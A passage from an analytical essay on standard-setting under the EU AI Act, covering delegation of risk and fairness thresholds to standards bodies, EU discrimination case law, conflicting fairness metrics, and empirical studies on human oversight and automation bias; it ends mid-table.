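| Log format (Article 12) | Yes, the Act lists what logs are for | Rarely, unless it decides which personal data to record | Low |
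| Tests against cyberattacks (Article 15) | Largely, the Act names types of attack | Rarely | Low |
| Controls for human overseers (Article 14) | Partly, the Act lists what overseers must be able to do | Sometimes | Medium |
| Minimum accuracy (Article 15) | Hardly, the level must be "appropriate" | Depends on the use | High for police, border and medical systems |
| Tolerable difference in errors between groups (Article 10) | Partly, through discrimination law | Yes | High |
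| Acceptable remaining risk to fundamental rights (Article 9) | Hardly, the risk must be "acceptable" | Yes | Highest |

A clause on acceptable risk to rights is more open to legal challenge than a fairness threshold. A judge can compare a fairness threshold with legislation and decades of rulings on discrimination, and can conclude that it permits too much. For an acceptable level of risk to privacy or to a fair hearing, the judge would have little beyond the Charter's general principles, so the committee would be setting both the level and the criterion for judging it.

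The result also depends on the type of clause. If JTC 21 tells providers to measure errors separately for men and women, the clause mostly passes the Meroni test, because a judge can check whether the method reveals the discrimination that the law prohibits. A procedural clause under which each provider sets its own level of acceptable risk avoids giving the committee the power to set that level. But it doesn't satisfy Article 52(1) any better, because a person affected by the system would still find no limit in legislation and would have to look for it in a company's files.

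### How public bodies can take a choice back

Legislators can write a number into the law. Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. Providers must keep their systems' logs for at least six months. No standards body can reduce either figure. But numbers in legislation become outdated, and the dispute over tar limits showed that legislators also need to control how engineers measure compliance.

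Legislators can also forbid a use altogether. For example, the Act bans AI that infers the emotions of employees at work, except for medical or safety reasons. With a ban, no committee has to decide how many errors such a system may make. A ban suits uses that legislators consider wrong even when the system works well, but not cancer detection, where they want the benefits and have to accept some errors.

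Delegated acts make numbers easier to update. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, and the Commission can amend this threshold. Legislators could do the same for high-risk systems, for instance by setting a minimum recall for melanoma apps and letting the Commission raise it as the technology improves. The 2024 text gives the Commission no such power over levels of acceptable risk or accuracy. If legislators added one, Article 290 would still require them to make the essential choice themselves, perhaps by stating that an app must not miss more melanomas than a dermatologist would.

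Common specifications, which KAN describes as implementing acts, need no new legislation. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission may adopt one if the standards bodies refused its request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. It must also be the case that no standard for the requirement has been cited and none is expected within a reasonable time. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, so for the late standards, whether the Commission may act now depends on what counts as a reasonable time.

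A common specification gives providers the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Providers that do not follow it must justify that their own solution is at least equivalent, so it binds them somewhat more than a harmonised standard does. The Commission, a public body, adopts it, so the objection that private bodies lack authority does not apply. But the Commission does so through an implementing act, with a committee of member states and no parliamentary veto. If a level of acceptable risk is an essential element, the Commission cannot lawfully set it in a common specification.

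Sweden's National Board of Trade wants the Commission to use common specifications only in "well-defined exceptional cases", with clearer safeguards to make the drafting transparent, inclusive and legitimate (Kommerskollegium, *Common Specifications*). At a hearing in March 2026, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum said that standards requested by the Commission "should not be outsourced" to the standardisation system, according to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee that represents employers, workers and civil society. He wanted an accountable body to develop them instead, citing the cost of taking part and the barriers for people with disabilities. Under the short-selling ruling, delegating this work to an EU agency with clear instructions would be legally safer than delegating it to a private association.

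The Commission can also cite only part of a standard. In January 2025 it cited three cybersecurity standards for radio equipment, EN 18031-1 to EN 18031-3, with restrictions. For example, a device that lets its user go without a password does not get the presumption of conformity under the clauses on passwords. The Commission could likewise cite an AI standard but exclude a clause that sets a minimum recall. That would remove the standards body's choice without replacing it, so the required recall would again depend on the word "appropriate".

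Member states and the European Parliament can demand such a decision by filing a formal objection under Article 11 of the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, even before the Commission cites the standard. The Commission may ask the standards body for a revision. Trade unions, patient groups and rejected job applicants have no right to object and must persuade a government or Parliament to do it for them. The objector must show that the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirement. Germany could try to show this for a sports floor with evidence of injuries, but a government that objected to the level of risk a standard treats as "acceptable" would first have to defend its own reading of the word.

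### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

The Commission has proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. According to *La Comisión adopta una propuesta para acelerar el desarrollo de normas* (2026), an announcement from the Commission's office in Spain, it would set clearer deadlines for requested standards and allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under defined conditions and safeguards. Companies could also use interim results to support a claim of conformity while the full standard is still being prepared.

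Interim results could help AI providers if the drafts are late again, but they make early decisions matter more. A draft on risk management, for example, might gain some legal weight before national bodies had commented and voted on it. How far this conflicts with Meroni would depend on whether the Commission examined interim results as closely as finished standards and whether the interim results carried a full presumption of conformity.

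The Commission could also send its requests to organisations other than the three recognised European bodies (CEN, CENELEC and the telecoms body ETSI). ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis from a Greek open-technologies organisation, calls this perhaps the most important change and welcomes it, since many major software standards come from groups without official recognition. More drafters may bring better expertise, but they do not add political authority, and some may lack the network of national bodies through which trade unions and consumer groups now take part.

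Common specifications would remain a "targeted fallback measure", as EUbusiness reported in *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission had already proposed in May 2025 to add them to older product laws, such as the one on personal protective equipment. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ points out that the two proposals contain different procedures and wants a single approach, with common specifications as a last resort.

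The proposal would also write the Court's rulings on free access into legislation and create repositories where anyone could read the standards. Standards organisations would have to involve small companies, civil society, researchers and public authorities more effectively. According to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, they would also have to publish a list of everyone who took part in developing each standard. For JTC 21, readers could see from such a list how many of the people drafting a clause on wrongful rejections work for companies that sell recruitment tools.

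Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC support the aim of faster standardisation but warn that several elements of the Commission's proposal could weaken and fragment the system. Parliament and Council have yet to decide, and Sweden's government sent the proposal out for comment only on 6 November, according to Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering* (2026).

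The measures the Commission announced would change who writes standards, how quickly they work and who can read the results, but would not limit which choices a standard may contain. Legislators could add such a limit during negotiations, for example by excluding from the presumption of conformity any clause that sets a tolerable level of interference with a fundamental right. JTC 21 could still write the clause and providers could follow it, but an authority would not have to presume that the level was lawful.

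## Non-discrimination law and fairness metrics

If JTC 21's standard on bias set a tolerable difference between error rates for men and women, judges could compare that figure with decades of discrimination law, which has its own test for unequal treatment with no numerical threshold.

### The test in EU law

Several EU directives prohibit discrimination, each on certain grounds and in certain areas of life. Directive 2000/43 covers racial and ethnic origin at work, in education and healthcare, and in the supply of goods and services. Other directives cover sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, mostly at work. The directives all define direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral criterion or practice that puts a protected group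 at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

A dispute over electricity meters shows how courts apply these definitions. In 1999 and 2000 the Bulgarian distributor CHEZ mounted all the meters in one mostly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, compared with 1.70 metres in other districts. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, could not read her meter and believed the company was overcharging her. CHEZ said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections. A court in Sofia sought guidance from the Court of Justice, which gave it in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015).

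| Step | Question | Court of Justice's view of the meters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination | Did ethnic origin determine the decision? | Possibly: CHEZ used the pylons only in districts known to be mainly Roma |
| Comparator | Who is in a comparable situation? | In principle, everyone in the same urban area whom CHEZ supplies |
| Particular disadvantage | Does the practice affect the protected group in particular? | Yes: residents could hardly check their meters, and the practice stigmatised them |
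| Legitimate aim | Is there an acceptable reason? | Yes, preventing fraud and accidents, but CHEZ had to prove that tampering happened and was still a major risk |
| Appropriate | Does the practice serve the aim? | Apparently yes |
| Necessary | Would a less restrictive measure work? | For the Bulgarian court to decide; other distributors had reportedly moved their meters back down |
| Proportionate | Is the harm excessive compared with the aim? | Apparently yes, since most residents had done nothing wrong |

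If ethnic origin determined the decision, the discrimination was direct, and CHEZ could not justify it by pointing to fraud. The law allows only narrow exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement. Indirect discrimination requires a disadvantage, but it need not be serious or obvious. The company's reasons for adopting the practice don't matter when deciding whether that disadvantage exists.

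A complainant must establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the burden then shifts to the other side to prove that there was none. Because companies hold most of the evidence, national courts must ensure that a refusal to disclose it does not defeat the law's purpose. CHEZ offered no evidence of tampering, and the Court of Justice did not accept as proof its claim that the tampering was "common knowledge".

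Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Agreement With European Values*, expect algorithms to cause mainly indirect discrimination. They are not greatly concerned about direct discrimination, because deliberately building it into a model would make the model less accurate. The CHEZ case, about electricity meters, gives some reason for doubt. CHEZ selected districts rather than individuals, but it could still have discriminated directly if it selected them because Roma lived there. A developer who picks a postcode for the same reason would be in a similar position.

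### Figures without a threshold

Nobody in the Bulgarian case had statistics on how many Roma lived in the district. The Court relied on the undisputed fact that CHEZ used the pylons only in districts known to be mainly Roma. In an earlier case, the judges had exact figures and still disagreed about how to interpret them.

Nicole Seymour-Smith, a secretary in Britain, lost her job after 15 months. She could not claim unfair dismissal because a rule introduced in 1985 required two years of employment. That year, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, asked how large such a gap had to be to count as discrimination. Seymour-Smith and another applicant argued that anything more than a minimal gap was enough if the statistics were reliable. The British government wanted to require a marked difference, and the European Commission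 proposed a test of statistical significance.

In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice adopted none of these as a general threshold. National courts must ask whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men can meet the requirement. The 1985 figures did not appear to show such a gap, but a smaller one could also be enough if it stayed fairly constant over a long period. National courts also had to decide whether the statistics covered enough people and whether they reflected chance or a short-term effect.

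The size of the gap also depends on how one expresses it.

| Way of comparing the 1985 figures | Result |
|---|---|
| Difference between the shares who met the requirement | 8.5 percentage points |
| Women's rate of meeting it, relative to men's | 89% |
| Women's rate of failing it, relative to men's | 138% (31.1% against 22.6%) |

A lawyer for the government would choose the second row, and a lawyer for the women would choose the third. The British courts also disagreed. According to the House of Lords judgment of 2000, available on the free legal database BAILII, the first court to hear the case found that the women had not shown a "considerably smaller" proportion, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the women. When the case returned from Luxembourg, a majority of the House of Lords held that the persistent gap was large enough, but accepted the government's justification for the rule.

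*La légitimité de la standardisation de l’équité par le Règlement (UE)* (De Cooman, 2025) compares the 8.5-point gap with a 50% gap that the Court treated as significantly high in a later case, Villar Láiz. There is no set answer to look up for the wide range of gaps between the two.

Under US federal guidelines from 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. For example, if an employer hires 50% of male applicants, the agencies would generally treat hiring fewer than 40% of female applicants as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not a definition of discrimination. The agencies can act on smaller gaps, and an employer can still justify a larger one. In *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, Law360 reports that the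 US employment regulator has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, apparently the 1978 guidelines.

The British figures would have passed the American test, since 89% is above 80%, yet two British courts found the gap large enough to require justification. A standard that accepted every ratio above 80% would therefore allow some practices that a European court might find unlawful.

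The Commission's proposal to use statistical significance has a different weakness, because significance depends heavily on the number of people. If an employer invites 10 of 20 men and 5 of 20 women to interviews, the women's rate is half the men's, but the gap is not significant at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, rates of 50% and 48% differ significantly, though few people would call that gap considerable. A significance test helps rule out chance, which is one of the things the Court wants judges to check, but it does not show how much inequality is too much.

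### Three measures of fairness

Computer scientists have developed dozens of fairness metrics, and three families dominate the debate. Suppose an employer uses a tool to decide which applicants to interview.

- Demographic parity means that the tool invites the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates means that qualified people have the same chance of an invitation in each group (the true positive rate, or TPR), and so do unqualified people (the false positive rate, or FPR). A weaker version, called equal opportunity, requires only the same TPR.
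- Predictive parity means that the same share of invited people is qualified in each group. This share is the precision, also called the positive predictive value (PPV).

All three sound fair, but simple arithmetic means a tool can rarely satisfy them all at once. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, credits proofs of this kind to Alexandra Chouldechova and to Jon Kleinberg and colleagues.

Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that is qualified. In a group of N people, p × N are qualified, and the tool invites TPR × p × N of them. If the precision is PPV, then for each qualified person invited there are on average (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unqualified ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of unqualified people invited. Dividing that by the total number of unqualified people, (1 − p) × N, gives

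FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Suppose a screening tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) and a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 in each of two groups. The false positive rate is p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR, where p is the share of applicants who are qualified (the base rate). The last two factors multiply to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in both groups. In group A, half the applicants are qualified, so p/(1 − p) is 1 and the false positive rate is 0.20. In group B, a fifth are qualified, so p/(1 − p) is 0.25 and the false positive rate is 0.05. When PPV and TPR are equal across groups, no method can also equalize the false positive rates unless the base rates are equal, the tool never invites an unqualified person, or it never invites a qualified one.

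With 1,000 applicants in each group, the employer could choose among these results. In the last row, the employer has 700 interviews to offer and knows exactly who is qualified.

| What the tool equalises | Group | People invited | Qualified people invited | Unqualified people invited | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and TPR | A | 500 | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% |
| | B | 200 | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 80% |
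| Both error rates | A | 500 | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% |
| | B | 320 | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 50% |
| Share invited | A | 350 | 350 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 100% |
| | B | 350 | 200 of 200 | 150 of 800 | 57% |

An employer that chooses predictive parity wants invited applicants from each group to be equally likely to be qualified. This mainly serves the employer, which doesn't want to waste interviews. It leaves group B with far fewer invitations, including fewer mistaken invitations to unqualified people.

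Choosing equal error rates means deciding that equally qualified people should face the same risk of a mistake. This protects individual applicants only if the employer can tell who is qualified. The training data usually record a proxy for qualification, such as how managers rated earlier employees. If those managers undervalued women, the tool can do the same even when its error rates, measured against those ratings, are equal.

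By choosing demographic parity, the employer decides that the tool should not reproduce the difference in base rates, perhaps because that difference reflects worse schools or biased ratings. As a result, 150 qualified people in group A in the example are not interviewed, while 150 unqualified people in group B are.

If the same tool were used to detect benefit fraud, a "positive" would be an accusation. At equal precision, innocent people in group A would be accused four times as often as innocent people in group B, only because fraud was more common in group A. Many people who would accept predictive parity in recruitment would reject it in fraud detection.

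The choice of fairness metric can greatly change a model's predictions. In *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, Roy and Papadopoulos (2025) used the Adult dataset to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the data, women were about 36% as likely as men to earn that much. A model trained for equal opportunity left a large gap between the sexes, while one trained for demographic parity predicted a high income for 25.94% of women and 27.92% of men.

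The researchers then trained a model to equalise the predictions within each occupation. The gap between the sexes stayed small, at 24% against 28%, but the model divided people sharply by wealth. It predicted a high income for more than 85% of the men and women with the top 5% of capital gains, and for less than 24% of everyone else. These percentages are weak evidence about recruitment tools, because predicting incomes differs from choosing whom to hire. But they show that a developer must decide which inequality to correct before choosing a metric. EU law partly determines that decision, because it protects people against discrimination by sex but generally not by economic status, which only some member states cover.

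### Why fairness resists automation

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that no metric can replace the legal test. A programmer has to decide in advance which groups to compare, how large a gap is too large and what would justify it. In EU law, judges decide these questions case by case, and the Court of Justice has deliberately left them room to do so. A program that fixed the answers in advance would replace the judges' interpretation with the programmer's. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also observe that, in the terms of legal theory, the ban on indirect discrimination is closer to an open-ended norm than to a rule.

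Even so, metrics can serve as evidence. The preamble to Directive 2000/43 mentions statistics as a way to establish indirect discrimination. A recruitment tool can also supply better evidence than a human manager. Unlike a manager, it can assess the same 1,000 applicants again with their career breaks left out, so an expert can count how many results change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell themselves propose a metric for this purpose, conditional demographic disparity, which compares the groups' results within categories such as the job they applied for. They think it should give courts a common starting point and leave the verdict to judges.

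But the choice of categories can decide the result. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company that invites half the applicants for warehouse jobs and a tenth of those for office jobs.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse applicants invited | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Office applicants invited | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All applicants invited | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

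Women do much worse overall, but the rates are identical within each type of job. Comparing rates within each type of job seems fairer if applicants chose freely between the jobs, but it hides the problem if the company showed its warehouse advertisements mainly to men.

The Bulgarian meter case raises the same difficulty. Within each district, CHEZ treated Roma and other residents alike, so a metric that compared people district by district would have shown no disparity. The Court of Justice found one because it compared customers across the whole urban area. It chose that comparison on legal rather than statistical grounds, because all of them had the same interest in reading their meters. Choosing the categories of a metric is therefore the same decision as choosing a comparator in court, and prescribing the categories in a standard would fix the comparator for every case.

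If the choice is left entirely to the provider, it can calculate several metrics and publish the one that makes its system look fairest, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". A standard could prevent much of this without setting a threshold, by requiring providers to report the same set of metrics for the same groups of people. It could also require them to measure combinations of characteristics, such as sex and age. According to Meding, it is still unclear whether the Court of Justice recognises discrimination that appears only in such a combination, so these measurements would be useful before the law is settled.

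### Bias in the AI Act and in the draft standard

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their datasets for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The Act does not define bias. By referring to prohibited discrimination, the legislature adopted the whole legal test for discrimination, including its open questions about comparators and justification.

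Providers may need data on ethnic origin or health to detect bias, and data protection law strictly limits the use of such data. The 2024 text of Article 10 contained an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission sought to move this exception to a separate article and extend it to other AI systems. This change is useful for measuring bias, but the Act as amended in July 2026 still contains no figure for how much bias is tolerable.

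Article 10 is also mainly about data, and De Cooman considers this focus too narrow. A recruitment tool can discriminate even when its data are sound, for example if its developer chose a target that rewards uninterrupted careers. The European Parliament had wanted fairness among the Act's binding principles, but in the final text it appears only in a recital, which explains the law without creating duties.

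The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, goes further, covering bias from the design of an algorithm as well as from data, according to the scope given in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*. In its 2023 request, the Commission asked for procedures to deal with proxy discrimination, in which a neutral detail such as a postcode stands in for a protected characteristic. CEN-CENELEC reported that the European trade union confederation ETUC proposed additional guidance on reducing bias after JTC 21 circulated a working draft in March 2026.

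The standard's scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by how they have specified the system. The deployer is the company or authority that uses the system, such as an employer. Engineers need a word like "unwanted" because every useful model distinguishes between people. A recruitment tool for welding jobs, for example, should favour candidates who can weld. But discrimination law does not depend on what a company wants. If an employer deliberately prefers applicants without career breaks, a tool that applies this preference has no unwanted bias on a literal reading of the standard, but a court may still find that the preference puts women at a disadvantage without justification.

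The sentence begins with "This includes", so the standard may also cover other biases. The drafters could remove the doubt by explicitly including bias that may lead to prohibited discrimination, whether or not the companies want that bias. This would match Article 10 without requiring JTC 21 to decide which biases are unlawful.

Equinet, the European network of equality bodies (national institutions that help victims of discrimination), published a guide by Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford. In *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, Mittelstadt (2024) predicts that the standards will offer methods for measuring bias but will probably not indicate whether a gap in performance is discriminatory or acceptable. Standards bodies have usually followed an existing consensus on such questions, partly because some doubt their legitimacy. Each provider will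 then have to decide which gaps are acceptable, and Mittelstadt advises equality bodies to watch how providers do this, for instance whether they overlook people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once.

The guide does not necessarily reflect the views of Equinet's 47 members. It is also not independent support for the 2021 article on why fairness cannot be automated, because Mittelstadt also co-wrote that article. De Cooman concludes, like Gornet, that standards must not define what is "fair enough", but draws on some of the same literature. The cases themselves are better support, because after Seymour-Smith a committee would find no threshold in EU law to copy.

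This has a practical drawback. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, warn that the drafters could produce a standard too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems. Small providers especially may prefer an imperfect number to none. A number could help them if it prompted an investigation. JTC 21 could require any provider whose tool invites women at less than 90% of the men's rate to investigate the cause, test alternatives and record the results. Exceeding 90% would not assure a provider that its tool was lawful. The committee would still be making a modest value choice about which gaps warrant investigation, but it would not be permitting any level of discrimination.

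### A rejected applicant goes to court

Suppose the Commission has cited a final version of prEN 18283 that requires providers to choose a fairness metric, justify the choice and test the system for each sex. A provider follows the standard and sells a recruitment tool to an employer. The tool was trained on managers' ratings of past employees, and it lowers the score of anyone with a career break of more than a year. A woman who spent two years caring for her father applies, gets no interview and sues the employer.

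| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Invited to an interview | 180 (30%) | 84 (21%) |
| Suitable, according to the provider's measure | 200 | 96 |
| Suitable applicants invited | 150 (75%) | 72 (75%) |

The provider chose equal opportunity as its metric and found no gap, because the tool invites 75% of suitable applicants of each sex. The provider's file contains the reasons for choosing this metric and all the test results.

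The woman's first problem is evidence, because she knows only that she was rejected. If the employer refuses to disclose how other applicants fared, the court must not let the refusal defeat her claim. An equality body may be able to help. Mittelstadt explains that under Article 77 of the AI Act, the bodies each government names can obtain the documentation the Act requires if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. The standard helps the applicant here because the figures for each sex might not exist without it.

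The court then has to choose which applicants to compare. The employer will point to the suitable applicants, among whom the rates are equal, and the woman to all applicants, among whom women are invited at 70% of the men's rate. She can argue that the provider's measure of suitability comes from managers who may have marked people down for career breaks, so the equal 75% rates reproduce the disadvantage. Seymour-Smith gives her some support, because in that case the Court of Justice compared all men and women in the workforce. But the judges still have to decide whether 21% is considerably less than 30%, and whether 1,000 applications are enough to exclude chance.

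If they find a particular disadvantage, the employer must justify it. Hiring people who will do the job well is a legitimate aim, but the employer must also show that career breaks predict poor work in this job. The cases on meters and dismissal suggest that common knowledge or generalisations will not be enough. An expert might then run the tool without the career-break data.

| | With career breaks | Without career breaks |
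|---|---|---|
| Men invited | 180 (30%) | 174 (29%) |
| Women invited | 84 (21%) | 100 (25%) |
| Suitable applicants found | 222 | 219 |

With the alternative, the employer would hold ten more interviews, lose three suitable candidates and invite 16 more women. A court would probably find that the employer could have used this less harmful version. If the employer lost 60 suitable candidates instead of three, the case would be much harder, and the judges could not use the standard or any metric to determine how many candidates an employer must be ready to lose for equal treatment.

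In this dispute, conformity with the standard is evidence that the provider looked for bias in a recognised way and that its measurements are reliable. But the presumption of conformity does not cover claims under discrimination law. The employer also cannot defend itself by saying it trusted a CE-marked product, because indirect discrimination does not depend on intent. The employer might recover its losses from the provider if their contract allows it.

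If the standard itself had set a limit, such as a maximum gap of five percentage points in the invitation rates of suitable applicants, the woman would still have the same legal rights. But the employer could tell the judges that European experts had examined the question and considered such a tool fair. A judge without statistical training might hesitate to disagree, even though the comparison the experts chose happened to hide the woman's disadvantage.

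## Human oversight and what can be tested

An employer accused of using a discriminatory recruitment tool may reply that the tool only advised a recruiter, who made the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight, relies on people like that recruiter to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows that the July 2026 amendments to the Act left this article unchanged.

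### The parts of Article 14

A provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article also requires a two-person check on remote biometric identification. An inspector can check some of these requirements by examining the product and others only by observing people using it, while some are matters of judgment.

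| Requirement | What an inspector can check in the product | What only a test with users can show | What somebody must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The instructions list known weaknesses | Whether users can tell which cases the system handles badly | How much understanding is enough |
| Awareness of automation bias | There is a warning and training material | Whether users reject wrong outputs | How many wrong outputs may get through |
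| Interpretation | The screen explains what a score means | Whether users read the score correctly | How serious a misreading must be to matter |
| Overriding | The override function works | Whether users override the right cases | How many good outputs users may overturn by mistake |
| Stopping | The system reaches a safe state in a set time | Whether users notice the danger soon enough | How much disruption a needless stop may cause |
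| Two-person check | The software blocks action until two people confirm | Whether the second person judges independently | Whether the delay is justified in police and border work |

EU and national legislators have kept one of these judgments for themselves. They may lift the two-person check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. For the other judgments, Article 14 requires only that the measures be "appropriate and proportionate" and suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

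The Act's clause on automation bias requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, but not that they resist it. An on-screen warning might satisfy a literal reading of the clause, though the general duty to make oversight effective would still apply.

The provider also does not control the workplace. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects 2,000 applicants. Reviewing every rejection takes a recruiter about 17 hours at 30 seconds each, or about 167 hours at five minutes each. The software is the same in both cases, but the employer decides how much time to pay for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, calls the design of the overseer's job an overlooked part of the problem. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient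 authority. A standard for providers can only help prepare for the employer's decisions about staff and review time.

### What the draft standard covers

JTC 21 originally put logging, transparency and oversight into a single draft, prEN 18229-1, and AESIA (2025), the oversight guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, still cited it under that title. The committee has since split the draft. Part 1 now covers only logging, and oversight has moved to prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body published on 7 August 2026 for comment until 7 October. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, part 3 is primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

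The headings in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) show what kinds of clauses the drafters have in mind.

| What the clauses concern | Subjects in the draft's table of contents |
|---|---|
| Design | Functions to disregard, override and reverse outputs; transition to a safe state; technical prevention of unreviewed biometric identifications |
| People | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias; training material; competency of biometric reviewers |
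| Procedure | Identifying risk scenarios; selecting and documenting measures; reviewing who does the oversight |

The draft distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It also has clauses on systems where real-time intervention is technically infeasible and on the "reaction timeframe".

Only the heading on automation bias mentions a test of how people behave. The effect of that clause will depend on whether it sets a pass mark or only requires the provider to run a test and record the result. The published sample of part 1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, hints at how the committee writes. The provider must determine the level of traceability "appropriate to its intended purpose", guided by questions such as whether a possible harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm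 and trace its cause. This procedural clause with a firm condition fits the prediction that JTC 21 would avoid fixing levels itself, but one sample on logging is weak evidence about oversight.

### Whether overseers correct mistakes

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

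About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory generic one. But using the generic system still made them choose Italians less often. Without AI, they slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when two applicants were otherwise alike. The fair system removed this preference. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024),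 a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the generic system turned the preference into a bias against women. The detailed results in the 2025 report show this reversal mainly among male professionals.

An auditor who counted overrides would have rated these people as very independent, but their overrides didn't keep the discrimination out of their choices or make those choices better. Lenders who used the generic system earned 110 points on average and would have earned 120 by always following it. That gap may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the system on separate data. In interviews, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

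Other experiments found far more deference. *BiasLab* (2026) cites one in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time, though they chose evenly between groups without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, which might make users either less alert or more surprised by an error.

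Other evidence suggests that people can resist wrong advice. In the ten datasets that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses, people made a first choice before they saw the advice. Those who were right and then received wrong advice kept their answer in 80% of cases. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to be careful.

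These results are hard to compare because the experiments measured different things. The survey suggests that automation bias is a smaller problem among experts at work than the early experiments implied, but the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task. A provider therefore cannot infer how a hospital's staff will perform from one test, let alone from the presence of an override button.

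### A performance threshold for overseers

A test of human oversight needs to measure at least how many wrong outputs the overseers catch and how many correct ones they reject. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI. Agreement is easy to count, but it includes cases where the AI's recommendation was correct and agreeing with it was not a mistake.

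In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings in which the researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors, so a provider could improve its result by planting obvious mistakes.

Now suppose overseers with these rates review 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and reverse every output they disagree with.

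| | System right 77% of the time | System right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
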